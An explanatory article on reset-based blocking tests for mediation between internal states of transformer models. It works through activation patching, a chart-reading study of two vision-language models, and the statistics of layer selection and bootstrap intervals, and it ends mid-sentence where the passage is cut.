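# Reset-based blocking tests for mediation between internal states in transformer models

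## The question the test answers

A reset-based blocking test is an experiment to find out whether one internal state of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, passes on the effect of an earlier one. The experimenter changes the earlier state, sees the model's answer shift, then resets a later state to the value it had before the change and measures how much of the shift disappears. If most of it disappears, the later state appears to pass on the effect. Such tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes internally. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) reports a test on models that read values off bar charts, and *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) reports one on models that answer questions about small graphs.

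### States, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (and also small patches of an image, in models that accept images). At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 28 in one of the two models Niu and colleagues used and 36 in the other. Token positions and layers form a grid, with positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. A *state* is one cell of that grid, meaning the activation vector at one token position after one layer.

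Each layer in a column adds its output to the vector it receives. The state after layer 10 is the state after layer 9 plus layer 10's output, and so on down to the input. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What layer 3 added is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between has added something that cancels it.

Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between positions. The rest of each layer works on every position separately. For each position, attention computes weights over the positions available to it and adds in a weighted sum of what they hold. Researchers say that one position "reads" another. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can read only itself and the positions before it. So if a word at position 5 changes the model's answer at position 40, attention carried the difference across. It may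 have done so in one step, or position 20 may have read position 5 at some middle layer and position 40 may have read position 20 at a later one. A blocking test checks whether the state at position 20 mattered as a relay.

### Activation patching and normalised restoration

The basic tool is activation patching, which overwrites part of one run of the model with values saved from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in" without any changes. The third run repeats the second, except that one saved activation replaces the model's own, and the model recomputes everything that depends on it. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the replaced component affects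 the choice. The run that supplies the value is called the *donor run*, and the run that takes it in is called the *receiver run*. Without the patch, the receiver run gives the baseline.

Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from an Italian version locates where the model holds the language of the sentence, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates the part that deals with the landmark. Even with a well-chosen pair, one state can hold several kinds of information. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, warns that replacing a whole state may carry over meaning, computational status and other context together.

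To compare patches, an experimenter needs a number. Let M be the score of the donor's answer minus the score of the receiver's answer, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda recommend the difference in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Niu and colleagues add up log-probabilities over all the tokens of each answer, because a number such as 35 may take more than one token. Either way, the *normalised restoration* is

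$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{receiver}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{receiver}}}$$

Suppose M is −4 in the unpatched receiver run, so that "Rome" is ahead, and 6 in the donor run. A patch that brings M to 4 gives R = (4 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 8/10 = 0.8, which means it has closed four fifths of the gap. R can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patch that raised M past the donor score to 7 would give 1.1, and one that pushed M further towards "Rome", to −5, would give −0.1. R becomes unstable when the donor and receiver scores are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero.

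### Why two separate patches leave the matter open

Patching studies often find that one group of tokens restores the answer in early layers and another group restores it in later ones. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a clear example from a task where the model must favour the correct description and the receiver run contains corrupted names. Copying in clean name tokens repairs the answer up to about layer 13. Copying in clean marker tokens has no effect before layer 13 and fully repairs the answer from layer 16 on (layer 19 for a held-out set of prompts). The description, state and question tokens restore nothing at any layer. These curves alone cannot establish that the names passed their content to the markers in the layers between. In this study, separate knockout experiments, which show what the decision depends on, point to the same window of layers.

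Two possible graphs link the input to the answer through the early state, A, and the late state, B. In the chain, arrows run from the input to A, from A to B, and from B to the answer. In the fork, arrows run from the input to both A and B, and from each of those states to the answer, but no arrow joins A to B.

Suppose that either signal in the fork is enough to produce the donor's answer, an arrangement that Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate. Restoring either A or B then recovers the answer. The same is true in the chain, because B recomputes its value from a restored A, and a restored B already holds what the answer needs. The layers at which each restoration works do not distinguish the fork from the chain either. In the fork, restoring A can stop working in later layers because the positions that needed A have already read it, and restoring B can start working only in later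 layers because B picked up its own copy of the information late.

The problem with B's donor value is that, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component copied from a late layer of the clean run was computed from clean versions of everything below it. Its content may well be sufficient for the answer, but that does not show whether B gains any information in the receiver run when only A is restored. Niu and colleagues similarly say that their own curves do not by themselves establish information transfer.

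The fork is possible even when the two inputs differ in a single token. Any difference at B must then have started at that token's position, but it may have left that position before the layer where A sits. Suppose A is at layer 10, and attention moved information about the token to B's position at layer 6. Restoring A does not change what B's position received at layer 6, so the graph is a fork that branches below A in the same column.

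Heimersheim and Nanda describe another arrangement that ordinary component patching cannot distinguish from the chain, in which A acts on the answer directly and B reads A and boosts or dampens the result. They recommend separating the two with path patching, which lets a patch reach only one chosen later component. A blocking test instead lets the restored A affect everything above it, but resets B to undo A's effect there.

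### The test as four runs

The experimenter chooses a *source state* (A) and a *candidate mediator* (B), a later state that may pass on part of A's effect. The donor run supplies the value for A. The test consists of four passes on the receiver's input. The example here uses the invented scores from above, where M is −4 at the baseline and 6 in the donor run.

| Run | Intervention | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
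| 1 | None (unpatched receiver) | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | Source restored | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Source restored, candidate reset | −1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Source restored, control state reset | 3.8 | 0.78 |

The *source effect* in run 2 is 0.80. The *blocking effect* is the drop from run 2 to run 3, which is 0.50. The *blocked share* is the blocking effect divided by the source effect, 0.50/0.80, or about 63 per cent. Resetting the control reduces the effect by only 0.02.

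Run 3 resets B to its value from run 1. In the fork, restoring A never changed B, so the reset overwrites B with the value it already had and R does not change. In the chain, A's effect passes only through B, so the reset removes everything A contributed and R falls to 0. The test therefore distinguishes two graphs that gave identical results under separate patching. Overwriting B with zeros would not separate the graphs this way, because zeros would change B in the fork as well.

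Real results usually fall between these extremes. If run 3 drops most of the way to run 1 while run 4 stays near run 2, this suggests that B passes on most of the source effect. If run 3 stays level with run 2, the effect seems to reach the answer by a *bypass*, a route that avoids what the experimenter reset as B. A partial drop like the one in the table suggests that B carries some of the effect and other routes carry the rest, though the booster arrangement would also produce it.

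Run 4 checks whether resetting the control position also lowers R. If both resets lower it, overwriting states at that layer may do damage at any position, or the signal may have spread to the control position too. In either case, the experimenter has not shown anything special about B. If R is barely higher in run 2 than in run 1, there is no source effect to block, so run 3 is uninformative.

### What papers call the reset value

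Some papers reset a state to its "clean" value and others to its "corrupted" value, but these can be the same operation applied in different directions of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which copies clean activations into a run on a corrupted input, from noising, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run. In a denoising experiment, the source state takes its clean value and the reset returns the later state to its corrupted value. A noising experiment swaps these two values. In both cases, the reset undoes the effect that changing the source had on the later state.

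Niu and colleagues copy states from an original chart into an altered one, so they call the values they reset to "counterfactual". Mohapatra and Bassett start from an ordinary prompt. They add a vector to the states of one sentence to shift them towards the opposite fact (for example, that an edge of the graph is present instead of absent). They then return chosen later states to their values from the same prompt without that intervention, which they call "downstream restoration". Mohapatra and Bassett therefore use *restoration* for what they do to the later state, while Niu and colleagues use it for what they do to the earlier one.

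From here on, *restoring* the source means giving it its donor value. *Resetting* a state means giving it the value it has in the receiver run when the source is not restored, regardless of which input a paper calls clean. The source is always the earlier of the two states under study, although Heimersheim and Nanda use "source" for the prompt that supplies the saved activations.

### Where the idea comes from

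The logic of these tests predates transformers. MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007), in *Mediation Analysis*, define a mediating variable as one that transmits the effect of an independent variable on a dependent variable. For a long time, psychologists looked for mediators mainly by measuring them and fitting regressions, a method Reuben Baron and David Kenny set out in 1986. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, objected that this evidence is essentially correlational, since a third variable may explain the relation between the mediator and the outcome. They argued that an experiment is usually better when researchers can manipulate the mediator.

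One example from Spencer and colleagues, a 1974 study by Zanna and Joel Cooper, comes close to a blocking test. Participants took a placebo and wrote an essay against their own opinion, and only some believed they had a real choice about writing it. Those who felt free to refuse shifted their opinion towards the essay if they had heard nothing about side effects, but not if they expected the pill to make them tense. Because participants who expected tension could blame the pill for their discomfort, Zanna and Cooper concluded that discomfort had caused the change of opinion. Spencer and colleagues say this inference requires that the manipulation really affect the suspected process and that it affect the outcome in no other way. A reset inside a transformer must meet the same two conditions.

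Psychologists later called such designs "blockage designs". The experimenter blocks the mediating process and checks whether the mediation relation disappears. *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis* (Maric, Wiers and Prins, 2012) credits the design to David MacKinnon and gives the example of an anxiety treatment with the cognitive therapy techniques taken out. *Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?*, a later psychology experiment, explains that if the mediator can no longer vary with the cause, the effect shrinks when the mediator carries part of it and vanishes when the mediator carries all of it.

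Mediation analysis reached language models with *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias that treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and its output. By 2026 the approach was broad enough for Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, to organise a survey of the whole field around the kinds of mediator that researchers choose. A blocking test moves the starting point inside the network: the cause is itself a state, and the question concerns what lies between that state and the answer. (Severed causal tracing, which holds a whole class of later components at their corrupted values, is an earlier relative.)

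Using neural networks also removes a difficulty that psychologists could not avoid. Zanna and Cooper could not give a participant exactly the level of discomfort that the same person would have felt without a free choice. A transformer can process the same input again with nothing else changed, so the experimenter can copy the corresponding value from run 1.

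## Setting up the test, with a chart-reading study as the example

Before the first reset in a blocking test, the experimenter chooses a pair of inputs, a score, a source state, a candidate mediator, and a layer for each of the two states. Niu and colleagues describe their choices in detail. They tested two openly available vision-language models, which accept an image and a text prompt together: Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct from Alibaba ("Qwen") and InternVL3.5-8B from the Shanghai AI Laboratory ("InternVL").

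### The pair of inputs

Each chart has up to three series of coloured bars over four to six categories, and the prompt asks for the exact value of one bar, identified by its series and category names. All names are invented words such as "Vije" and "Bebe", so a model cannot guess a value from what a name means. It has to find the series name in the legend, match the colour to a bar and read the bar's height off the axis.

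For the blocking test, Niu and colleagues pair each chart with a copy in which two legend entries are swapped. Suppose Vije is blue and Zede is orange, and at Bebe the blue bar reaches 35 and the orange bar 20. The right answer for Vije at Bebe is 35 in the original chart, but 20 in the copy, where Vije is orange. The bars, the axis and the prompt are the same in both. The donor run uses the original chart, and the receiver run uses the swapped copy.

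Such a pair isolates which series goes with which colour. It is also useful for studying relays because the word "Vije" in the prompt is identical in the two runs. Its states can therefore differ only if attention has brought in something from the image.

An easier way to make a receiver input is to add random noise to the part that matters. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps between similar, equally valid inputs. When they patched groups of layers in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to locate factual recall, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and they recommend swaps. The problem would be worse in a blocking test, because the experimenter copies a state from the receiver run into a run that the source has partly repaired. If noise had produced that state, a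 fall in R might reflect damage instead of a lost signal. A noisy input also has no correct answer of its own to compare with the donor's.

Swaps take more work to build because every position in one input must correspond to the same position in the other. Niu and colleagues therefore draw all their charts on a fixed layout, with the legend and labels in set places. A swap also reveals nothing about what the two inputs share, so the legend pairs, for example, cannot show how a model reads the axis.

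In other edits, the study changed a bar's height, the axis scale or the category labels. The legend swap suits a blocking test best because the legend's information seems to leave its original place early. When Niu and colleagues restored the states at a changed bar, the effect fell to half its initial size about 60 per cent of the way through Qwen's layers and 69 per cent of the way through InternVL's. When they restored the axis region in Qwen, the effect fell to half at 81 per cent. The effect of restoring the legend faded earlier than both. If the model still gives the right answer once that effect has faded, some other state must hold what it needs from the legend, and that state is a possible mediator.

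Niu and colleagues generated 500 charts and asked about every bar, which gave 5,932 questions. Of these, 5,732 were about charts with at least two series, which a legend swap requires. They then kept the 5,121 pairs (89 per cent) for which both models answered exactly right on both charts and the two right answers differed. They used the same 500 of these pairs for both models.

The filter helps keep the denominator of R away from zero. If a model gives the donor's answer on the donor chart and the receiver's answer on the receiver chart, the two unpatched scores are normally well apart. Because both models get the same questions, a difference between them cannot come from one model having easier charts.

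The drawback of this filter is that the results cover only charts that both models read correctly. For legend swaps, it discards only a tenth of the usable pairs, because each model answers about 97 per cent of the original charts correctly. But when the edit changed the axis scale, only 63 per cent of pairs passed, and those could easily differ from the ones it discarded.

### The score

To get the log-probability of a whole answer, Niu and colleagues feed the model that answer one token at a time, whatever it would have written itself (a procedure known as teacher forcing), and add up

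$$S(a) = \sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid \text{chart}, \text{prompt}, a_{<t}).$$

M is then S for the donor's answer minus S for the receiver's.

M scores the complete answer because two answers can share a first token. For example, if the answers are 35 and 32 and the model writes numbers digit by digit, both begin with "3". A score based only on the first token would then be zero in every run, and R would be 0/0. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.9, and then gives "5" a probability of 0.8 and "2" a probability of 0.1, the complete answers have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.09, and M is log(0.72/0.09) = log 8, or about 2.1.

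For answers of one token, this score is the same as the logit difference that Zhang and Nanda recommend. Turning logits into probabilities subtracts the same constant from every token's logit on the log scale, and the constant cancels:

$$\log P(a) - \log P(b) = z_a - z_b,$$

where z is the logit. The whole-answer score therefore keeps the main advantage that Zhang and Nanda found in logit differences over plain probabilities, which is that it can detect components that push against the right answer. Once the right answer's probability is close to zero, a further push barely changes the probability, but it still changes the logit.

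A two-digit answer adds up more negative terms than a one-digit answer, which lowers its score. But every run uses the same two answers, so any part of this penalty that stays constant between runs drops out of R.

A more serious drawback is that log-probabilities can change a lot without visibly changing what the model writes. If an answer's probability falls from one in a million to one in a hundred million, M changes by 4.6. An R of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70 per cent of the answers have changed.

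Averaging R also requires care. Niu and colleagues compute R for each question and average the results, so a single question with a small denominator can distort the mean. They report that no pair had a denominator below one millionth. That rules out division by zero, but a denominator of 0.1 would pass the same check and multiply any noise in M by ten. Requiring correct answers at both ends is a better safeguard against small denominators.

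The experimenter should choose the score before looking at any results. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices affect circuit discovery, the search for the components of a model that together produce a behaviour. He ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and turned each resulting circuit into a short standardised claim, for example that early layers dominate. When two combinations both yielded a claim, the claims disagreed 73 per cent of the time. Holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered this to 59 per cent, while fixing any other single setting lowered it by about 3 percentage points at most. The metrics also differed greatly in how often they yielded a circuit, which may explain part of their effect. Mahale studied one small model on one task and ran no blocking tests, so his percentages may not apply here. Still, an experimenter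 who tries several scores and keeps the one with the largest blocking effect is using the same freedom to choose settings that produced those disagreements.

### The source and the candidate

The source in this study is the set of states at the two swapped legend entries, including their colour keys and names. Each model divides the image into a grid of tokens, 48 by 48 in Qwen and 16 by 16 in InternVL. Niu and colleagues select every token whose cell touches one of the entries.

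Patching a tight selection of tokens limits what else is transferred, but it may miss information that has spread to neighbouring tokens. Niu and colleagues checked this in Qwen by expanding each selected token to the 3-by-3 block around it on a coarser grid. This roughly doubled the number of legend tokens but raised mean restoration, measured where the image enters the language model, by only 0.013. The tight selection was therefore sufficient for the legend, but not for the axis, where the same expansion added 0.175.

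To find a candidate mediator, the chart-reading study restored one location at a time, at every layer, and plotted the mean R as a curve. The locations tested were the legend entries, the series name in the prompt, the last token of the prompt, and the "target bars", which are the two bars that the swap switches the answer between. The category name in the prompt and a pair of bars at another category served as comparisons.

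Both models show the same broad order. The legend restores the answer best in early layers, and then its effect fades. The series name restores it in the middle layers, and the last prompt token in later ones. The target bars restore little at any layer, so these curves give no sign that the model marks the right bar as "the Vije bar" at the bar's own position and then uses that mark to answer.

The series name is a better candidate mediator than the last prompt token, although both restore the answer at some depth. The model produces the first token of its answer from the last prompt position, so resetting that position at the top layer would undo any change to the first answer token, whatever route the information took. A reset is informative only if the signal could have bypassed the candidate. The signal could bypass the series name because the last prompt token can also attend to the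 image directly.

Niu and colleagues drew these curves using the same 400 questions on which they later measured the blocking effect. Using different questions would have been cleaner, since a location that looks promising by chance on one set may also do well when measured again on that set. The risk is small here because they were choosing among a handful of locations, and the series name was an obvious candidate before they drew the curves.

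### Choosing layers without flattering the result

Each model has dozens of layers, and nobody knows beforehand at which layer the legend information reaches the series name. Niu and colleagues split the 500 questions into a pilot set of 100 and a held-out set of 400. On the pilot set, they first restored the legend at each layer in turn and kept the layer with the largest mean R. With that source layer fixed, they reset the series name at each deeper layer and kept the one where the reset reduced R the most. They did this separately for each model, then measured the effect on the held-out questions at the chosen layers only.

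The split is necessary because the largest of many noisy measurements is usually too large. Suppose that a reset has no effect at any layer, and that the measured drop in R varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. (The intervals that Niu and colleagues report for R imply a similar spread.) The mean over 100 questions then has a standard error of 0.25/√100 = 0.025. A single layer chosen in advance would show a drop of zero on average. If the experimenter tries several layers and reports the best, the expected result is 0.025 times the expected largest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution:

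| Layers tried | Expected largest draw | Apparent drop when the true drop is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.047 |
| 35 | 2.11 | 0.053 |

If the true drop were 0.05 at each of 20 layers, the largest drop measured on the pilot set would average about 0.097, nearly double the true value. Measuring the chosen layer again on 400 new questions brings the expected value back to 0.05, because the noise that inflated its pilot result does not carry over to the new questions.

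The table overstates the inflation because it treats the noise at each layer as independent. Neighbouring layers hold similar states and are tested on the same questions, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. The inflation is also smaller when one layer's true effect is much larger than the others'. Even so, an error of 0.03 or 0.05 would matter when comparing a candidate with a control whose true effect is close to zero.

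Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the same bias in real data. They trained simple classifiers on the internal layers of networks for brain recordings, to see which layer made a label easiest to read. Choosing the layer by its score on the test data, instead of on separate validation data, raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the conclusion about whether the best layer beat the network's output layer. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this kind of error circular analysis. They recommend setting the criteria in advance or selecting on one part of the data and testing on another.

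Splitting the questions makes intervals about 12 per cent wider, because 400 are left for the test instead of 500. The layer chosen on the 100 pilot questions may also be slightly worse than the true best, in which case the held-out effect understates what the best layer would give. Searching for the source layer first and then the reset layer avoids testing all 378 pairs of an earlier and a later layer among Qwen's 28, but it may miss the pair with the largest blocking effect.

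Because the layer was chosen for its large effect, the held-out figure estimates the drop at a favourable layer, and a typical layer would show less. The control positions were tested at the same layer, even though it was chosen to suit the series name. Publishing the pilot curves alongside the chosen layer numbers lets readers see whether the best layer lies on a broad plateau or a single spike. A plateau would be more reassuring, because a small error in choosing the layer would hardly change the result.

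Niu and colleagues also kept all questions about the same chart on the same side of the split. The 500 questions came from 417 charts, of which 334 supplied one question and 83 supplied two. If they had assigned questions at random, about 27 charts would have had one question on each side, and the peculiarities of those charts could have influenced both the choice of layer and the final estimate.

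### Why the resampling goes by chart

The held-out mean would differ slightly with another set of charts. To estimate by how much, Niu and colleagues use the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. They draw a new sample from the existing one with replacement, so some items may repeat and others may be left out, and compute the mean again. They do this 5,000 times and use the range containing the middle 95 per cent of these means as a confidence interval.

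The interval comes from sampling whole charts, each with all its questions. Two questions about the same chart share its colours, layout, names and axis. If the model has trouble reading the legend for one question, it probably does for the other too, so the second question adds less new information than a question about another chart would. Sampling questions individually would ignore this and could make the interval too narrow.

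Biologists call the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 per cent. Makin and Orban de Xivry give the example of ten people measured twice. An analyst who treats the measurements as 20 independent data points needs a correlation of only 0.44 for statistical significance, instead of the 0.63 required with ten.

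Resampling by chart cannot make much difference in the chart study, because most charts appear only once among the 500 questions. Even if the two questions from a repeated chart always gave identical results, the standard error would rise by only about 15 per cent. Niu and colleagues report intervals with and without the correction for the comparisons between bar regions, and these are nearly the same. The correction would have mattered far more if they had used all 5,932 questions. There are almost 12 questions per chart in that set, so if all the questions on a chart gave identical results, the true standard error would be more than three times the naive one.

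### The results

On the 400 held-out questions, restoring the legend alone brought R to 0.910 in InternVL and 0.967 in Qwen, so the source effect covers nearly the whole distance between the two answers in both models. Niu and colleagues then reset one later location at a time, at the layer they had chosen for the series name. Brackets give 95 per cent intervals from the chart-level bootstrap, and the last column for each model gives the blocked share.

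| Location reset | InternVL: R after reset | Drop | Share | Qwen: R after reset | Drop | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 [0.886, 0.932] | – | – | 0.967 [0.954, 0.978] | – | – |
| Series name in prompt | 0.701 [0.676, 0.727] | 0.209 | 23% | 0.541 [0.518, 0.564] | 0.426 | 44% |
| Category name in prompt | 0.909 [0.886, 0.932] | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.932 [0.918, 0.944] | 0.035 | 3.6% |
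| Target bars | 0.909 [0.886, 0.932] | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.967 [0.954, 0.978] | 0.000 | 0% |
| Bars at another category | 0.910 [0.886, 0.932] | 0.000 | 0% | 0.967 [0.954, 0.978] | 0.000 | 0% |

The blocked share for the series name is about 23 per cent in InternVL (0.209/0.910) and about 44 per cent in Qwen (0.426/0.967). Niu and colleagues write that the reset "substantially reduces" the source effect, which is fair, but most of the effect still reaches the answer, 77 per cent in InternVL and 56 per cent in Qwen. Some of this remaining effect may have reached the series name again above the reset layer, since the reset applies to only one layer.

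The series name clearly matters more than the comparison positions. Resetting the category name, which is in the same prompt, removes almost nothing in InternVL and 0.035 in Qwen. Resetting the bar regions removes 0.001 or less, but restoring the target bars had hardly changed the answer, so those positions probably held little for a reset to remove.

We also can't tell from these numbers how many answers changed. Either chart of a legend pair could have been the original, so the unpatched scores in the two runs should be roughly equal and opposite on average. In that case, an R of 0.5 corresponds to a tie between the two answers. By that measure, InternVL's average score after the reset still clearly favours the original answer, while Qwen's is close to a tie. It would be useful to report how often the preferred answer changes alongside the mean R, and this needs no extra runs.

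Qwen's share for the series name is about twice InternVL's, but this doesn't establish that Qwen relies on the series name twice as much. The two shares come from different layers in models with different image grids, and each reflects a reset at only one layer, the best found in a pilot of 100 questions. If InternVL spreads the transfer over more layers, the same test would give it a smaller share even if the series name were equally important in both models. The ranking is the same in both, with the series name far ahead of every other location.

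### An interval for the drop itself

The paper's results table gives intervals for R after each reset but none for the blocking effect, which is the difference between two means. Readers cannot calculate the exact interval for this difference from the intervals for the two means, because both means come from the same questions. They rise and fall together, so much of the variation between charts cancels in the difference.

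Four invented questions show how much pairing can help:

| Question | R, source restored | R, source restored and candidate reset | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Across questions, R after source restoration has a standard deviation of 0.18, but the drop in R has a standard deviation of only 0.013. Separate intervals for the two columns of R would make the drop of about 0.2 look uncertain, even though it is almost the same in every question.

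To form a paired interval, the experimenter first computes the drop for each question i,

$$D_i = R_i^{\text{source}} - R_i^{\text{source + reset}},$$

and then applies the chart-level bootstrap to these drops. In every repetition, the experimenter draws as many charts as the held-out set contains, with replacement, adds up D over all their questions and divides by the number of questions. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 5,000 results are the ends of the interval. Niu and colleagues give this procedure in their appendix for comparing two conditions on the same questions, and they report paired intervals for their bar regions, so the blocking effect would need no new method.

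Whether or not the two means are correlated, the margin of error for their difference is at most about the sum of their published margins. For the series name, this gives a difference of 0.209 ± 0.049 in InternVL and 0.426 ± 0.035 in Qwen, both far from zero. For the category name, which is the control, the difference in Qwen is 0.035 ± 0.025. This interval also excludes zero, so the small drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

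Claiming that the reset is selective requires a further comparison. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn against inferring that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, and recommend testing the difference directly. The difference for each question is R after the category-name reset minus R after the series-name reset. Its mean is 0.208 in InternVL and 0.391 in Qwen, and the same bootstrap would give the intervals.

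For the blocked share, the experimenter should divide the mean drop by the mean source effect within each bootstrap repetition and take the percentiles of those ratios. Averaging a separate share for each question would be a mistake, because a few questions with small source effects could dominate the mean. For example, a question with a source effect of 0.05 and a drop of 0.10 has a share of 200 per cent.

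Plotting the individual drops also helps, because a mean of 0.209 could come from a similar drop in every question, or from a complete loss in about a quarter of the questions and no change in the others. The second pattern would suggest that InternVL uses the series name as a relay for some charts and a different route for others. This is worth checking because the two models often differed on individual questions when Niu and colleagues restored different parts of the image. The models' average curves had similar shapes across depth, but questions with high restoration in one model often did not have high restoration in the other. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two models' restoration was 0.37 for the changed bar top and 0.17 for the axis scale.

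### How far the result reaches

Both models read these charts almost perfectly, and the charts are simple, with vertical bars, whole-number values, an axis that starts at zero and no gridlines or decoration. Niu and colleagues note that natural charts have irregular styling, annotations, cut-off axes and text that is hard to recognise. Real series names also carry meaning. A model may associate legend labels such as "Coal" and "Solar" with taller or shorter bars, and those associations could give it a way to reach the answer that invented words don't.

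The held-out questions do not remove this limitation. They come from the same chart generator and prompt template as the pilot questions. They therefore protect against choosing a layer by luck, but anything peculiar to the template affects both sets equally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing patching results on held-out families of prompts, which here could mean a differently worded question or a legend in another corner of the chart. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends both resampling the input data, as Niu and colleagues do, and repeating the analysis with different counterfactual inputs. A bootstrap over charts cannot replace the second check, because every resampled chart has undergone the same kind of swap.

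Restricting the study to solved cases also limits what the result shows. If the transfer from the legend to the series name sometimes fails, and the model then misreads the chart, the filter removes those charts. The shares of 23 and 44 per cent therefore describe how much of the legend's effect depends on the series name when the model succeeds. They don't show whether a failure at the series name causes the model's errors. Testing that would require pairs with at least one wrong answer and a score that still works for them.

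## What the blocking effect measures

The blocking effect can differ from the effect that the mediator's new value would have alone. In some models, one is zero while the other equals the whole source effect. Telling them apart requires measuring four combinations of source and mediator values, but the test described so far measures only three.

### Four cells and a fifth run

Let Y(s, m) be the normalised restoration R for source setting s and mediator setting m. The source setting s is 1 if the experimenter restores the source and 0 otherwise. The mediator setting m is 1 if the mediator has the value it takes when the source is restored, and 0 if it has the value it takes when the source is not restored.

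| | Mediator value without restoration (m = 0) | Mediator value with restoration (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Source not restored (s = 0) | Y(0,0): run 1, unpatched receiver | Y(0,1): run 5 |
| Source restored (s = 1) | Y(1,0): run 3, source restored and mediator reset | Y(1,1): run 2, source restored |

In run 2, the mediator takes its new value without any further intervention. In run 5, which is an addition to the basic test, the experimenter processes the receiver's input again without intervening on the source, and overwrites the mediator with its vector saved from run 2.

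Four differences between the cells matter, besides the source effect Y(1,1) − Y(0,0):

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{blocking effect} &= Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\\
\text{remaining direct effect} &= Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\\
\text{insertion effect} &= Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\\
\text{interaction} &= Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)
\end{aligned}$$

"Direct" here covers every bypass, however many other states lie along it. Y(0,0) is zero by the definition of R, but keeping it in the formulas makes the proof easier to follow. Adding the last three quantities gives

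$$[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)] + [Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)] = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0),$$

because Y(1,0) and Y(0,1) cancel and one −Y(0,0) is left over. The source effect is therefore the sum of the direct effect, the insertion effect and the interaction. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides leaves Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) on the right, so

$$\text{blocking effect} = \text{insertion effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

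The interaction is how much more the mediator's change adds to R when the source's other effects are present than when they are absent. Run 5 is needed to tell how much of a blocking effect is interaction. In the invented example from the first section, the reset lowered R from 0.80 to 0.30. That drop of 0.50 could be an insertion effect of 0.50 with no interaction, an interaction of 0.50 with no insertion effect, or an insertion effect of 0.90 with an interaction of −0.40.

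### Three worked cases

| Case | Y(0,0) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(1,1) | Direct | Insertion | Interaction | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Mixed | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (b) Either route suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (c) Both routes required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the mixed case, the reset removes 0.6 of the effect, but inserting the mediator's new value alone produces only 0.3. The other 0.3 appears only when the mediator and the bypass change together. This means that 60 per cent of the effect depends on the mediator, but half of that also depends on the bypass, so the bypass contributes to more than the remaining 40 per cent.

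When the route through the mediator and the bypass can each produce the donor's answer alone, resetting the mediator does not change the answer, because the bypass still produces it. A blocking effect of zero therefore does not show that the mediator received no signal from the source.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, that fits the case where the model needs both routes. A drug activates proteins in the body, then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone. Preventing the activation therefore removes the whole benefit, and so does activating the proteins but withholding the drug.

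A transformer could behave like this if restoring the source changed both where the last prompt token attends and the content at those positions. New content at a position has almost no effect while the attention weight there is near zero, but it can determine the answer once the weight rises.

### Why shares need not sum to 100 per cent

The bypass has a blocked share too. To find it, the experimenter keeps the mediator at its new value and removes the source's effect everywhere else, which is what happens in run 5. The loss is Y(1,1) − Y(0,1). Adding the two losses and dividing by the source effect gives

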